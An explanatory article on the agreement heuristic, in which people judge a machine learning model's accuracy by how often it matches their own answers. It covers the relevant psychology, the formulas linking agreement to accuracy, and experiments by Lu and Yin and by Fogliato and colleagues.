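# Judging a model by whether it agrees with you: when early agreement is a guide to accuracy and when it misleads

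## What does it mean to judge a model by whether it agrees with you?

People who use a machine learning model (a program that has learned from past data to predict or recommend) often can't check whether its answers are right, and many compare them with their own answers instead. If the model's answers mostly match what they already thought, they take it to be accurate, and if its answers keep contradicting theirs, they think less of it. Psychologists have studied this habit for decades in people who take advice from other people, but research on whether people also judge models this way is much newer.

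A hypothetical loan officer receives a new model that recommends approving or rejecting applications. She decides ten applications on her own before looking at the model's answers, which match hers on nine. Nobody has told her how often the model is right, and it is too early to know whether any of the ten loans will be repaid. Nine out of ten still feels like a good score, and she will probably give the model's recommendation more weight on the eleventh application than if it had matched her on four.

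*Early agreement* is how often a model's first answers match the answers a person gave before seeing them. The officer's early agreement with the model is nine out of ten. *Accuracy* is how often the answers are right, judged here by whether the borrower repays. Someone who takes early agreement as a sign of accuracy is using a rule of thumb, the *agreement heuristic*. Early agreement and accuracy can differ widely. With nine matches, the model could be right on all ten applications, if the officer erred on the one where they disagreed. It could also be right on only six, if both erred on three of the nine and the model alone erred on the tenth. How much she can infer from the nine matches depends on how often she is right herself and on whether she and the model tend to err on the same cases.

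### Why people fall back on agreement

*Performance feedback* is information on whether the model was right. It can come case by case (this applicant repaid, that one defaulted) or as an overall score, such as 85% correct on last year's applications. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give several reasons why people often lack it. A model's designers may not share how well it performs. The outcome may not be known for years, as with college admission, long-term investment and matchmaking. Sometimes the decision prevents anyone from seeing the outcome, as when a college turns a student away and never learns how that student would have done there.

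Lending has the same structure. The officer eventually learns which approved borrowers repaid, but never learns whether the people she rejected would have. The mistakes she discovers by waiting are therefore all wrongful approvals.

A person judging an adviser always has her own answer and a sense of how sure she is of it. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, use both in a rule they call the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. If she is certain of her answer, she can be just as certain that an adviser who contradicts it is wrong, and she should give that adviser less weight in future. If she was half guessing, the contradiction should count against the adviser less. They point out that the rule yields an estimate after a single encounter, unlike methods that need repeated observations.

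The rule depends on how well the person's confidence matches her accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung define confidence as the likelihood of being correct, given the evidence and the decision made. *Calibrated confidence* matches how often the person is right, so about 80% of the applications on which the officer feels 80% sure turn out as she expected. (Pescetelli and Yeung use "calibration" a little differently, for how closely confidence and accuracy vary together.) A *high-confidence case* is one on which the person feels sure, whether or not she is right. If the officer is sure but wrong, she will rate the model lower for being right. In a pilot, Lu and Yin found that most people answered some of their questions wrongly and with high confidence.

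### Answer, advice, answer again

Most experiments on the subject use a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The participant (the "judge") answers a question alone, sees the answer of an *adviser* (a person or a program), and then gives a final answer. In Lu and Yin's version, the participant makes a yes-or-no prediction about the outcome of a speed date, sees the model's prediction, and submits a final one. Pescetelli and Yeung flash two boxes of dots on a screen for 160 milliseconds and ask which box holds more. Their participants mark answer and confidence together on one scale, from "100% sure left" to "100% sure right", so the experimenters can detect a small loss of confidence as well as a change of mind.

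*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people sort good AI advice from bad. In 20 of them, participants answered before seeing the advice and again afterward. Four experiments, including some of those 20, showed participants the case and the advice together. That procedure leaves no first answer to compare with the last, so it can't show whether the advice changed anything. The review also gives a reason for caution about the whole literature, since 20 of the 22 experiments recruited novices and seven used a simulated AI.

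*Reliance* is how far a person's final answers follow the model's. Researchers commonly measure it in two ways. The *agreement fraction* is the share of all cases in which the person's final answer matches the model's. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the model's answer.

Suppose the loan officer reviews fifty more applications. Her first answer differs from the model's on ten of them, and she switches to the model's answer on six. Her switch fraction is 60%, and after advice she agrees with the model on 46 of the 50, or 92%. A colleague's first answer differs from the model's on five of the fifty, and he never switches. His switch fraction is zero, yet his agreement after advice is 90%. The two officers' agreement fractions are almost the same, although the model's advice changed only her answers.

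Agreement before advice and agreement after it are therefore separate quantities, and Lu and Yin warn readers in a footnote not to confuse them. Agreement before advice shows how alike the person and the model were to begin with, while agreement after advice also reflects the model's influence. The later agreement can still measure reliance in an experiment like theirs, where randomly formed groups answer the same final questions and see the same model answers, so any difference between groups in how much they agree with the model must come from what they saw earlier. Ordinary use has no such control. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes a narrower practice, in which researchers count how often users agree with wrong outputs. That count still includes people who had made the same mistake before seeing any output.

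Newer experiments replace the single recommendation with a conversation. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38 and 44% of participants in every condition went from approval to rejection after talking with an AI. These percentages are shares of all participants, so they are not switch fractions. Like switch fractions, they measure how many people changed their answer, but not whether they moved toward the right one.

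Reliance also differs from trust, which is an attitude. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found in interviews and think-aloud sessions that students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems, largely because social barriers kept them from approaching the experts. The opposite is also possible. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may highly trust a system that aligns with them without ever having assessed its advice, which amounts to the agreement heuristic.

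### Where the idea comes from

Lu and Yin took their hypothesis from older work on how people treat one another's opinions. One source is *naive realism*, the conviction that one sees matters objectively and that people who disagree do so out of error or bias. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) connects it to a broader tendency to see others as more prone to bias than oneself.

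Liberman, Minson and colleagues (2011), in *Naïve realism and capturing the “wisdom of dyads”*, measured how far people move toward a partner's estimate when it differs from their own. In pairs, 82 people stated their views on ten issues, such as whether the words "under God" should leave the Pledge of Allegiance, and estimated what percentage of a pool of participants had answered yes. The partners then exchanged views and estimates and estimated again. Each person started with a $30 bonus and lost a dollar for every percentage point of error, so giving too little weight to a partner's estimate cost them money. On average, people moved 28.6% of the way toward their partner's estimate, when giving both estimates equal weight would have meant moving 50%. They also rated their own estimates as more objective than their partner's, and people who saw a wider gap in objectivity gave their partner's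 estimate less weight. This is a correlation, but a random variation in the procedure supports a causal reading. People who had to rate the objectivity of both estimates before revising gave their partner's more weight than people who did the rating afterwards.

The *false-consensus effect* is, loosely, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's view. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, defined it in relative terms, as people who make a choice thinking it more common than those who make the opposite choice do. In one of their studies, they asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Sixty percent agreed. Those who agreed guessed, on average, that 62% of their peers would do the same, and those who refused guessed that 33% would. A person's own choice influences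 the estimate, but the estimate can still be accurate, as the first group's nearly was. Pescetelli and Yeung cite a 1989 argument by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that one's own belief is legitimate evidence about what other people believe, so this influence is not simply foolish. But someone who expects reasonable people to share her answer will readily see a different answer as a fault in the adviser.

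*Advice discounting* is the behavior that follows: people give advice less weight than its quality warrants, and their own first opinion more. For numerical estimates, researchers express this as the weight of advice,

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate),

which is 0 when a person ignores the advice, 1 when she adopts it outright and 0.5 when she splits the difference. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, asked 50 people to estimate the number of coins in photographs of a glass, and gave them advice that was off by 20% of the true number. The mean weight was 0.24. On the photograph where people did worst, they began about 177 coins too low and, with the advice in front of them, finished about 113 too low. In a later study the weight rose to 0.51 for participants who heard that the adviser had trained for the task, against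 0.20 for those who heard that the adviser had not. The trained adviser's estimates were also better, so the label did not act entirely alone. Still, discounting clearly responds to what people believe about the source.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their first opinion. According to *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, participants in two of Yaniv's experiments estimated the dates of historical events and gave near advice the most weight and far advice the least. Wang and Du averaged the distance over each participant's six estimates and found no separate effect of distance, so the result may depend on the task or on how one measures distance.

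It is debatable whether any of this is a mistake. *Why Do People Give Less Weight to Advice the Further It Is...* shows that a rational person can behave this way if she knows her own competence better than the adviser's, because a distant answer then suggests that the adviser is poor. This fits the loan officer on her first day with the model fairly well. But rationality does not seem to explain all of the discounting. The chapter *Context of advice* cites experiments in which people combined estimates accurately, even allowing for differences in ability, as long as none of the estimates was their own. Discounting also makes people less accurate than they could be. In the second study by Liberman and colleagues, 130 Israeli business students cut their average error by 1.6 percentage points, from 18.4 to 16.8, after seeing a partner's estimates. Simply averaging the two estimates would have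 cut it by 2.5 points.

### Two ways to go wrong

*Over-reliance* means following a model when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. In a yes-or-no task, the person's first answer, the model's answer and the person's final answer combine as follows.

| First answer | Model's answer | Final answer matches the model | Final answer differs from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
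| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Person rightly holds out |
| Wrong | Right | Person rightly gives way | Under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right throughout | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong throughout | Person escapes a shared mistake |

Researchers disagree on how to count the "wrong throughout" case. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional view, used in ten of their 22 experiments, that counts it as over-reliance because the person ends up accepting wrong advice. Ten others use a 2023 scheme that excludes every case in which the person and model agreed from the start, since the advice may have changed nothing. The choice matters a good deal when a model shares its user's mistakes, because such a model produces many "wrong throughout" cases and the newer scheme excludes them all.

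The loan officer's first ten applications can lead to either error. If the model matches her judgment on nine of them, she may trust it enough to reject a later applicant she would have approved. When that applicant would have repaid, her deference is over-reliance. If she instead uses a model that is better than she is at judging self-employed people, whom she underrates, it might disagree with her on four of the first ten applications, and she might conclude that it is unreliable. She then shows under-reliance when she ignores its recommendation to lend to a self-employed baker who would have repaid. In both cases she turns away a good borrower, so she never sees the repayment that would have revealed her mistake.

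## How much can agreement reveal about accuracy?

To estimate the model's accuracy from its agreement with her on nine cases in ten, the loan officer has to assume something about her own accuracy and about where she and the model make mistakes. The simplest assumption is that they make *independent errors*, meaning that they are no more likely to be wrong on the same cases than they would be by chance.

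### The formula for independent errors

In a task with two possible answers, a person and a model agree when both are right and when both are wrong. Let *a* be the person's accuracy and *b* the model's. With independent errors, both are right with probability ab and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), so

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Pescetelli and Yeung use this formula for a judge and an adviser. Suppose the officer is right on 70% of applications. A model that is right on 80% will match her on 62%: the 56% where both are right and the 6% where both are wrong. A model that is right on 60% will match her on 54% (42% plus 12%). The models differ by 20 points in accuracy but only 8 points in agreement, because the less accurate model shares more of her mistakes.

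The formula can also take the form

agreement = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)b,

which is a straight line in b. Each extra point of model accuracy adds 2a − 1 points of agreement. That is 0.4 points for an officer who is right 70% of the time and 0.9 for one who is right 95% of the time. For an officer who does no better than a coin toss it is zero, and every model will match her half the time. For one who does worse than a coin toss the line slopes downward, and the better model will match her less often.

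Agreement is more informative when there are more possible answers, because a person and a model that are both wrong may choose different wrong answers. If each application had four possible outcomes and mistakes were spread evenly across the three wrong ones, the officer who is right 70% of the time would agree with the better model on 58% of cases and the worse one on 46%, a gap of 12 points.

### How many cases it takes

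An observed rate of agreement also varies by chance. Suppose the officer compares the two models on separate batches of applications. She wants a test that mistakes two equally good models for unequal ones only 5% of the time (the 5% level) and detects the real difference 80% of the time (80% power). The standard calculation for comparing two proportions gives the numbers in the last column.

| Officer's accuracy | Agreement with the 80% model | Agreement with the 60% model | Cases needed from each model |
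|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 70% | 62% | 54% | About 590 |
| 95% | 77% | 59% | About 100 |
| 100% | 80% | 60% | About 80 |

The bottom row also describes someone with full performance feedback, who can compare the model's answers with the truth. An officer who is right 70% of the time and has only her own answers for comparison needs about seven times as many cases.

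Ten cases are therefore very weak evidence. If the 70% officer tried each model on ten applications, the better model would agree with her more often in only about 55% of such comparisons. The worse model would agree with her more often in about 28%, and the two would tie in about 17%.

### Using your own answers as the answer key

People who judge a model by agreement may skip the formula and count each match as a correct answer and each mismatch as an error, so their estimate of the model's accuracy is the agreement rate. Pescetelli and Yeung call this the Consensus strategy and point out that it assumes a disagreeing adviser has no chance of being right.

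If the errors are independent and the model beats chance, this estimate is lower than the model's true accuracy by (1 − a)(2b − 1). Suppose the 70% officer works with a model that is right on 95% of applications. They agree on 68% of applications, so she estimates the model's accuracy at 68%. Of the 32% on which they disagree, the model is right on 28.5% and she is right on 3.5%. Her method counts every disagreement against the model, but the model is right in 89% of them, so she will usually be wrong if she follows her own judgment when they differ.

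If a person is right 70% of the time, even a flawless model would agree with her only 70% of the time, because it would disagree whenever she was wrong. Agreement still ranks models correctly, because a more accurate model agrees with her more often. She could use it to choose between two models, but it can never show her that a model is more accurate than she is.

Solving the formula for b removes the shortfall:

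b = (agreement − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1).

With agreement at 68% and her own accuracy at 70%, this gives the correct 95%. But she needs to know her own accuracy, and the result is very sensitive to it. Overestimating her own accuracy makes her underestimate the model's. If she believed she was right 80% of the time, she would put the model's accuracy at 80%, and if she believed 90%, she would put it at about 73%.

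### When the errors overlap

People and models often make *shared errors*, meaning that they tend to be wrong on the same cases. Pescetelli and Yeung expect this whenever two judges rely on the same incomplete information or have the same biases. A bank that trains a model on its officers' past decisions might well get one that repeats their mistakes, and a model tuned to please its user could repeat the user's mistakes as a result of that tuning.

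A few extra shared mistakes can hide a large difference in accuracy. If the officer is right on 70% of applications, the model is right on 60%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 12 applications in 100. If both are wrong on 16 instead, with their individual accuracies unchanged, then both must be right on 46 instead of 42, and their agreement rises from 54% to 62%. The officer would see the same agreement with a model that was 80% accurate and whose errors were independent of hers.

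Very high agreement can be a warning. If the officer is right 70% of the time, even a perfect model will match her on only 70% of applications in the long run. With a perfect model, she would still see nine or ten matches in the first ten about 15% of the time, by luck. But if the rate stayed at 90% over several hundred applications, luck would no longer explain it. Either she is more accurate than she thinks, or the model is making many of her mistakes.

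Without any assumption about where the errors fall, agreement still limits how far apart the two accuracies can be. Every case on which only one of the two is right is a disagreement. The model's accuracy exceeds the person's by the share of cases on which only the model is right, minus the share on which only the person is right. That difference can't be larger than the two shares added together, and together they can't exceed the share of disagreements. Hence

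a − (1 − agreement) ≤ b ≤ a + (1 − agreement).

In other words, the model's accuracy lies within one minus the agreement rate of the person's own. If the officer is right on 70% of applications and agrees with the model on 80%, the model's accuracy can be anything from 50% to 90%. Both extremes are possible:

| Out of 100 applications | If the model is right on 90 | If the model is right on 50 |
|---|---|---|
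| Both right | 70 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Only the model right | 20 | 0 |
| Only the officer right | 0 | 20 |

When the officer and the model differ, she should always adopt its answer in the middle column and never in the right-hand column. She can't tell from the agreement rate which column she is in, because both give 80 matches and 20 mismatches.

At full agreement the range shrinks to a single point, b = a, so the model is exactly as accurate as the person on those cases. If an officer is right on 95% of the applications, the model is too, and the same holds if she is right on only 55%. She cannot tell from the agreement which figure applies to her. She also has no sign that the model will improve on her judgment, since it has yet to give her an answer she did not already have.

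### Giving sure cases more weight

The officer also knows how sure she was of each answer. Suppose she is 80% sure that an applicant will repay, and the model predicts a default. If her confidence is calibrated, she has a 20% chance of being wrong, and because there are only two possible answers, the model is right if she is wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung therefore give the disagreeing adviser a 20% chance of being right on that case, whereas counting agreements would give it zero. At 99% confidence the chance would be 1%, and at 55% it would be 45%.

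The 20% takes account only of the officer's confidence, so it suits a model about which she knows nothing, one that for all she can tell is as likely to be wrong as right. If she already has good reason to think that the model is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of hers, the chance that it is right in this disagreement is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1),

or about 69%. She should now side with the model, even though her confidence in her own first answer was the same 80%.

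Over many cases, the officer's confidence helps because it shows which comparisons are informative. Suppose her 70% accuracy comes from being 90% sure and right 90% of the time on half the applications, and guessing and being right 50% of the time on the other half. Suppose also that each model is equally accurate on both halves. When she guesses, every model matches her half the time, regardless of its accuracy. When she is sure, the 80% model matches her on 74% of applications and the 60% model on 58%. Using only the sure cases, she needs about 130 of them from each model to tell the two apart. To get that many, she needs about 270 applications for each model, less than half of the 590 she needed when she ignored her confidence.

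She can also discover that a model is more accurate than she is. A model that is right 95% of the time would agree with her on 86% of her sure cases. If she puts that rate into the formula, with her accuracy on those cases set at 90%, she gets 95%. Pescetelli and Yeung consider this a particular advantage of using confidence, since good advisers agree most consistently with the answers a person is surest of.

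All of this fails if her confidence is not calibrated. Suppose she is right on only 60% of the cases on which she feels 90% sure. The 95% model will match her on 59% of them, and because she still believes she is right on 90%, she will calculate that the model is right on about 61%. If she is right on only 40% of these cases, perhaps because she has learned a false rule about some kind of borrower, the 95% model will match her on 41% of them and the 60% model on 48%. The better model then looks worse on the very cases where she feels qualified to judge it. Pescetelli and Yeung give the example of someone at a blind tasting who is certain that his wine is very expensive. If he is mistaken, he may keep taking a brilliant sommelier who disagrees with him for a novice.

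### Is the inference circular?

The officer uses her answers to grade the model, and may then use the model's agreement to feel surer of those answers. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, acknowledge that this can look like circular reasoning, which would strengthen her beliefs whether or not they were accurate. They answer that two judges can have "a shared truth and unshared error". The facts of each case lead both toward the same answer, and they disagree when their separate mistakes lead them to different ones, so judges who agree often are probably both accurate. The formula supports this as long as the officer is right more often than not and makes her mistakes independently of the model. She doesn't have to be right on any particular application.

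Robyn Dawes defended a similar inference in the debate over the false-consensus effect. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain his argument by comparing one's own opinion to a chip drawn from an urn. If every mix of colors was equally likely beforehand, drawing one blue chip should raise the estimate of the blue share from 50% to 67%, and drawing one chip of another color should lower it to 33%. In the sandwich-board study, the guesses of 62% and 33% were both close to the estimates this calculation gives for people with no other information. Dawes (1999) adds that the correlation runs both ways between how common a behavior is and whether a given person does it, so even a single observation helps in estimating how common the behavior is.

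Krueger and Clement accept that the inference is legitimate but show that people take it too far. They asked 122 students whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality test and what percentage of the population would agree, then compared the estimates with the actual percentages. Someone who used her own answer only as evidence would give higher estimates for statements she agreed with, but would not systematically overestimate their popularity. The students did overestimate it, and the correlation between agreeing with a statement and overestimating its popularity averaged 0.16. Neither warning students about the bias nor showing them the true percentage after every estimate reliably reduced it, even when the two were combined. In another experiment, the bias persisted even when people knew that 20 randomly chosen others had all given the same answer. By Dawes's argument,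 the officer can count her own answer as evidence about a model, but she is likely to give it too much weight.

The charge of circularity is more serious when your belief comes from the source you are judging. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) distinguishes two ways of estimating a source's reliability. Outcome-based updating checks its reports against what turned out to be true, and expectation-based updating checks them against what you currently believe. The agreement heuristic is a form of expectation-based updating. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) illustrates this kind of updating with someone telling you that the Earth is flat, which should make you slightly more inclined to believe the claim and less inclined to trust the person.

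The philosopher Erik Olsson put this kind of updating into a mathematical model. An agent believes a hypothesis with probability P and spreads her trust over every possible reliability x, from a source that always lies to one that is always right. When the source reports that the hypothesis is true, she multiplies the weight on each x by

xP + (1 − x)(1 − P)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Suppose she starts with no opinion (P = 0.5) and with an average trust of 67%, spread so that higher reliabilities get proportionally more weight. The source's first report leaves her trust unchanged, because she has no view for it to match or contradict, but it raises her belief to 67%. The source then repeats itself. The second report matches her belief, so her trust rises to 70% and her belief to 80%. Yet she held that belief only because the same source had given it to her, and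 the numbers would be identical if both reports were false. This really is circular.

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, simulated agents of this kind, each of which received ten reports from one source. Their beliefs ended up about as accurate as those of agents who kept their trust fixed at 66%. An agent that began by mildly trusting a systematic liar never detected the lying, because the lies were consistent with one another. The researchers tested a second well-known model with much the same result, and concluded that neither model could establish a source's reliability without a record of past success. Agents estimated reliability better when they knew beforehand how often hypotheses of that sort were true, especially when such hypotheses were almost always or almost never true. Even then, their beliefs about the hypothesis itself became little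 more accurate. Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, similarly concludes that judging a source by one's expectations can beat a fixed guess about its reliability, but only if the background knowledge behind those expectations is accurate enough.

Talking to others does not reliably fix the circularity of judging sources by your own beliefs. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 agents who shared their beliefs with neighbors. When the evidence from the world was right 66% of the time, agents who also updated their trust approached the truth faster at first than agents who communicated with fixed trust, but fell behind later. In some runs they split into opposing camps, because each side had come to treat the other's reports as evidence for the opposite.

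The loan officer is in a better position than these agents if she reads each application and answers before she sees the model's recommendation. Suppose her own reading leaves her 90% sure that an applicant will repay. In Olsson's model, with the same starting trust of 67%, a matching recommendation raises her trust to 74% and a conflicting one lowers it to 55%. These changes rest on evidence that did not come from the model. The inference becomes more circular as her reading becomes less independent of the model. For example, after months of reading its recommendations, her judgments might come to follow the model's. She would still answer before seeing each recommendation, but her answers would no longer be an independent check.

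Outcomes are not entirely free of this problem either. Von Sydow and colleagues note that outcome-based updating takes the final outcome as certain, and ask what justifies that certainty. People don't observe a pregnancy directly, but infer it from a growing belly or, later, a baby. Von Sydow and colleagues still consider the distinction useful in practice, because by ordinary standards people can know such an outcome when it arrives. *The emergent basis of expert trust (2025)* presents a simulation in which people learn through trial and error whom to rely on. That could help the officer only if she could recognize an error.

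### What a third judge adds

Even with independent errors, the officer has one agreement rate and two unknown accuracies, her own and the model's. A third independent judge makes the problem solvable without any outcomes. Rearranged once more, the formula for two judges becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Suppose a colleague answers the same applications independently. There are now three pairs of judges, with three agreement rates, and three unknown accuracies. If the officer agrees with the model on 68% of applications and with her colleague on 62%, and the colleague agrees with the model on 77%, the three products are 0.36, 0.24 and 0.54. Multiplying the two that involve the model and dividing by the third gives

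(2b − 1)² = (0.36 × 0.54) / 0.24 = 0.81,

so 2b − 1 is 0.9 and the model is right 95% of the time. The same steps put the officer at 70% and her colleague at 80%. She has to assume that all three do better than chance, because three judges who were wrong exactly as often as these are right would produce the same agreement rates. She also needs many cases, since luck affects all three rates.

Shared errors distort this calculation too. Suppose the two officers learned lending from the same manager and picked up some of the same mistakes, so they agree on 70% of applications instead of 62%. If everyone's true accuracy stays the same, the calculation now underestimates the model's accuracy at about 85% instead of 95%, and overestimates the officers' at 76% and 89% instead of 70% and 80%.

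## Do people rely more on a model that agreed with them early?

The formulas show what a person could learn from a model's agreement, but not whether people use agreement this way. To test that, an experiment has to vary how often a model agrees with people while keeping its accuracy the same. If the model that agreed more often were also more accurate, people might rely on it more because they had noticed its accuracy. In 2021 Lu and Yin published three experiments that tried to do this, all using predictions about speed dates.

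### Three models with the same accuracy

The speed dates came from an earlier study that recorded whether each person wanted to see their date again. For each case, participants saw 22 facts about a speed dater and the date, such as their ages, how much the speed dater valued attractiveness in a partner and how attractive he or she had found the date. In the pilot, 315 people each answered 20 of 214 cases and rated their confidence. Lu and Yin used the quarter of cases with the highest average confidence as their high-confidence cases, and the quarter with the lowest as their low-confidence cases. Because these labels are based on averages, a particular participant could still feel unsure about a high-confidence case.

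In the first experiment, 301 online workers answered 20 high-confidence cases and then 10 low-confidence ones. At least 80% of pilot participants had given the same answer on each of the first 20, so Lu and Yin could guess what most new participants would say and write the model's predictions in advance. The majority answer was right on 14 of the 20. Each participant saw one of three invented models, which matched the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases.

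| Model | Matches where the majority was right (14 cases) | Matches where the majority was wrong (6 cases) | Total matches | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | 8 | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| Medium agreement | 11 | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| High agreement | 14 | 6 | 20 | 14 |

Each of the three models was right on 14 cases, or 70%. Lu and Yin started from the model that always matched the majority and reversed some of its predictions. For every correct prediction they made wrong, they made a wrong one correct, so accuracy stayed the same. They also kept the share of "yes" predictions the same across the models.

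The models were equally accurate, but the low-agreement model was potentially more useful to someone who always gave the majority answer. The high-agreement model made all of the majority's mistakes, so it could not help such a person. The low-agreement model was right on all six cases that the majority got wrong, which made it a *complementary model*, one that tends to be right where the person is wrong. Someone who gave the majority answers and somehow knew when to follow this model instead could have got all 20 cases right.

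Participants did not always side with the majority, so their actual early agreement with the three models averaged 45%, 67% and 90%. They never learned whether they or the model had been right. Each earned an extra dollar if their final prediction on one randomly chosen case was correct, which gave them a small financial reason to take good advice.

On the last 10 cases, every participant saw the same predictions, seven of which were right. The high-agreement group relied on these predictions more than the low-agreement group did, with a difference of d = 0.34 for the agreement fraction and d = 0.49 for the switch fraction. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread among individuals. The medium group did not differ reliably from either of the others. The switch fraction is more informative because it counts only cases where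 the participant initially disagreed with the model. If switch fractions follow a bell curve, a d of 0.49 means that a random member of the high-agreement group would have a higher switch fraction than a random member of the low-agreement group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

People whom the model had agreed with more often early on followed it more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. On the three later cases where it was wrong, the high-agreement group's final answers matched the model's more often, and the differences among the groups were statistically significant. Early agreement made people more willing to follow the model but no better at choosing when to follow it.

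After the first 20 cases, participants guessed the model's accuracy and rated it on several scales. Those who had seen more agreement thought the model more accurate, more competent, more reliable and easier to understand, and they had more faith in it. All of these differences were significant at the 0.1% level, although the three models were equally accurate. Habit could have led participants in the low-agreement group to keep ignoring the model later, since it had contradicted them on about 11 of the first 20 cases, but habit alone would not explain why they also thought it less accurate.

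The effect is moderate, and Lu and Yin tested for it under conditions likely to produce it. They chose low-confidence cases for the last part to make any effect as large as possible, and their participants were laypeople predicting something in which nobody has much expertise. The effect also depended on participants not knowing how well the model performed, since it disappeared in Experiment 2, where they learned the model's overall accuracy before the last 10 cases.

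### How sure people were when they agreed and disagreed

In Experiment 1, people tended to feel sure about all of the early cases. In ordinary use, people also agree and disagree with a model on cases they are unsure about. For Experiment 3, Lu and Yin recruited 402 new workers and separately varied whether people felt sure on the cases where the model agreed with them and whether they felt sure on the cases where it disagreed.

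Participants began with 12 cases. The model gave the majority answer on six, which were all high-confidence cases for half the participants and all low-confidence cases for the rest. It contradicted the majority on another four, which were also either all high-confidence or all low-confidence, depending on the group. The last two cases were the same for everyone, and the model matched the majority on both. In all four groups, the model was right on 10 of the 12 cases and was supposed to agree with participants on eight. Participants received no feedback and then answered the same 10 low-confidence cases as in Experiment 1.

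Lu and Yin predicted two separate effects: people would rely more on the model if they felt sure when they agreed with it, and less if they felt sure when they disagreed. Neither effect appeared in every condition. Feeling sure while disagreeing lowered reliance only when people had also felt sure while agreeing (d = 0.28 for the agreement fraction and 0.27 for the switch fraction). When people had mostly agreed with the model on cases they were unsure about, their confidence while disagreeing made no significant difference.

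This makes some sense if reliance depends on how a person rates the model compared with herself. After the first 12 cases, participants guessed the model's accuracy and their own. Those who had agreed with the model on unsure cases rated it lower than other participants did, but they also rated themselves lower. Those who had disagreed with it on unsure cases rated it higher and themselves lower. The gap between the two guesses varied across the four groups in much the same way as reliance did, but neither guess did so by itself.

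Lu and Yin suggest that people check a model for obvious mistakes by looking at where it contradicts them on cases they are sure of. If it seems to make none, they count its agreement on other cases they are sure of as evidence of competence. Agreement on cases they are unsure of can't show that the model is right, but it might make them feel that it reasons as they do. Consistent with this, participants who had agreed with the model on unsure cases reported slightly more faith in it. Lu and Yin present these explanations as conjecture. Based on them, they warn that people who have little confidence in their own judgment on a task may not be alarmed enough when the model contradicts them on one of the few cases they are sure of.

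There is a problem with the analysis, though. The four groups did not end up with the same early agreement. Out of 12 cases, the average number of matches was:

| | Sure when disagreeing | Unsure when disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Sure when agreeing | 7.46 | 8.27 |
| Unsure when agreeing | 6.61 | 7.33 |

Unsure people stray from the majority answer more often, so they sometimes disagreed with the model on cases where it was supposed to agree with them, and agreed with it on cases where it was supposed to disagree. To compare groups with similar agreement, Lu and Yin looked for the widest range of agreement within which the groups no longer differed significantly. They therefore analyzed only the 308 people who had matched the model on eight cases or fewer.

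Random assignment makes groups comparable because participants' traits don't affect which group they join. Dropping people afterward can undo this if the groups lose different kinds of people, and here they probably did. In the group that averaged 8.27 matches, the cutoff would have removed many people whose guesses on the unsure cases happened to match the model's. In the group that averaged 6.61, it would have removed far fewer. Nobody knows whether the people who were left differed in their willingness to take advice. The effects were also small, and the pattern was not the one Lu and Yin set out to test, so Experiment 3 is weaker evidence than Experiment 1.

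### A study in which reliance barely moved

Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment, reported in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, and found very little effect. ("Homophily" means a preference for people like oneself.) Participants read descriptions of criminal defendants in Pennsylvania and predicted whether each would be arrested again within three years. For each defendant, they gave a yes-or-no prediction, a probability and a confidence rating, then saw the model's prediction and could revise their answers.

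The first part had 15 cases, five easy and 10 hard. Earlier participants had split almost evenly on the hard cases. Fogliato and colleagues had trained two real models of equal accuracy (66%) that gave opposite predictions on these cases, so after a participant answered, the experimenters could show a prediction that either agreed or disagreed with that answer. Each participant saw a matching prediction on one, five or nine of the 10 hard cases. This controlled agreement more tightly than Lu and Yin did, because it used each person's actual answers rather than the majority's. In the second part, everyone saw predictions from the same model on 15 new cases, without feedback.

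Early agreement had almost no effect on the agreement fraction in the second part. The switch fraction was about nine points higher after five matches than after one, but only among people who had received no feedback, and the difference was not statistically significant. On the hard cases alone, the rise from one match to five was significant on all measures of reliance, again only without feedback. Nine matches produced no more reliance than five. People's ratings of the model's helpfulness followed a similar pattern, but the small rise from low to medium agreement had disappeared by the end of the study.

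Agreement did change people's confidence in themselves. Without feedback, participants who had seen five matches rated their own predictive ability 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had seen one. Those who had seen nine rated it another 0.17 points higher, though this further increase was not clearly significant. Among participants who learned after each case whether the defendant had been arrested again, agreement had no detectable effect on self-confidence.

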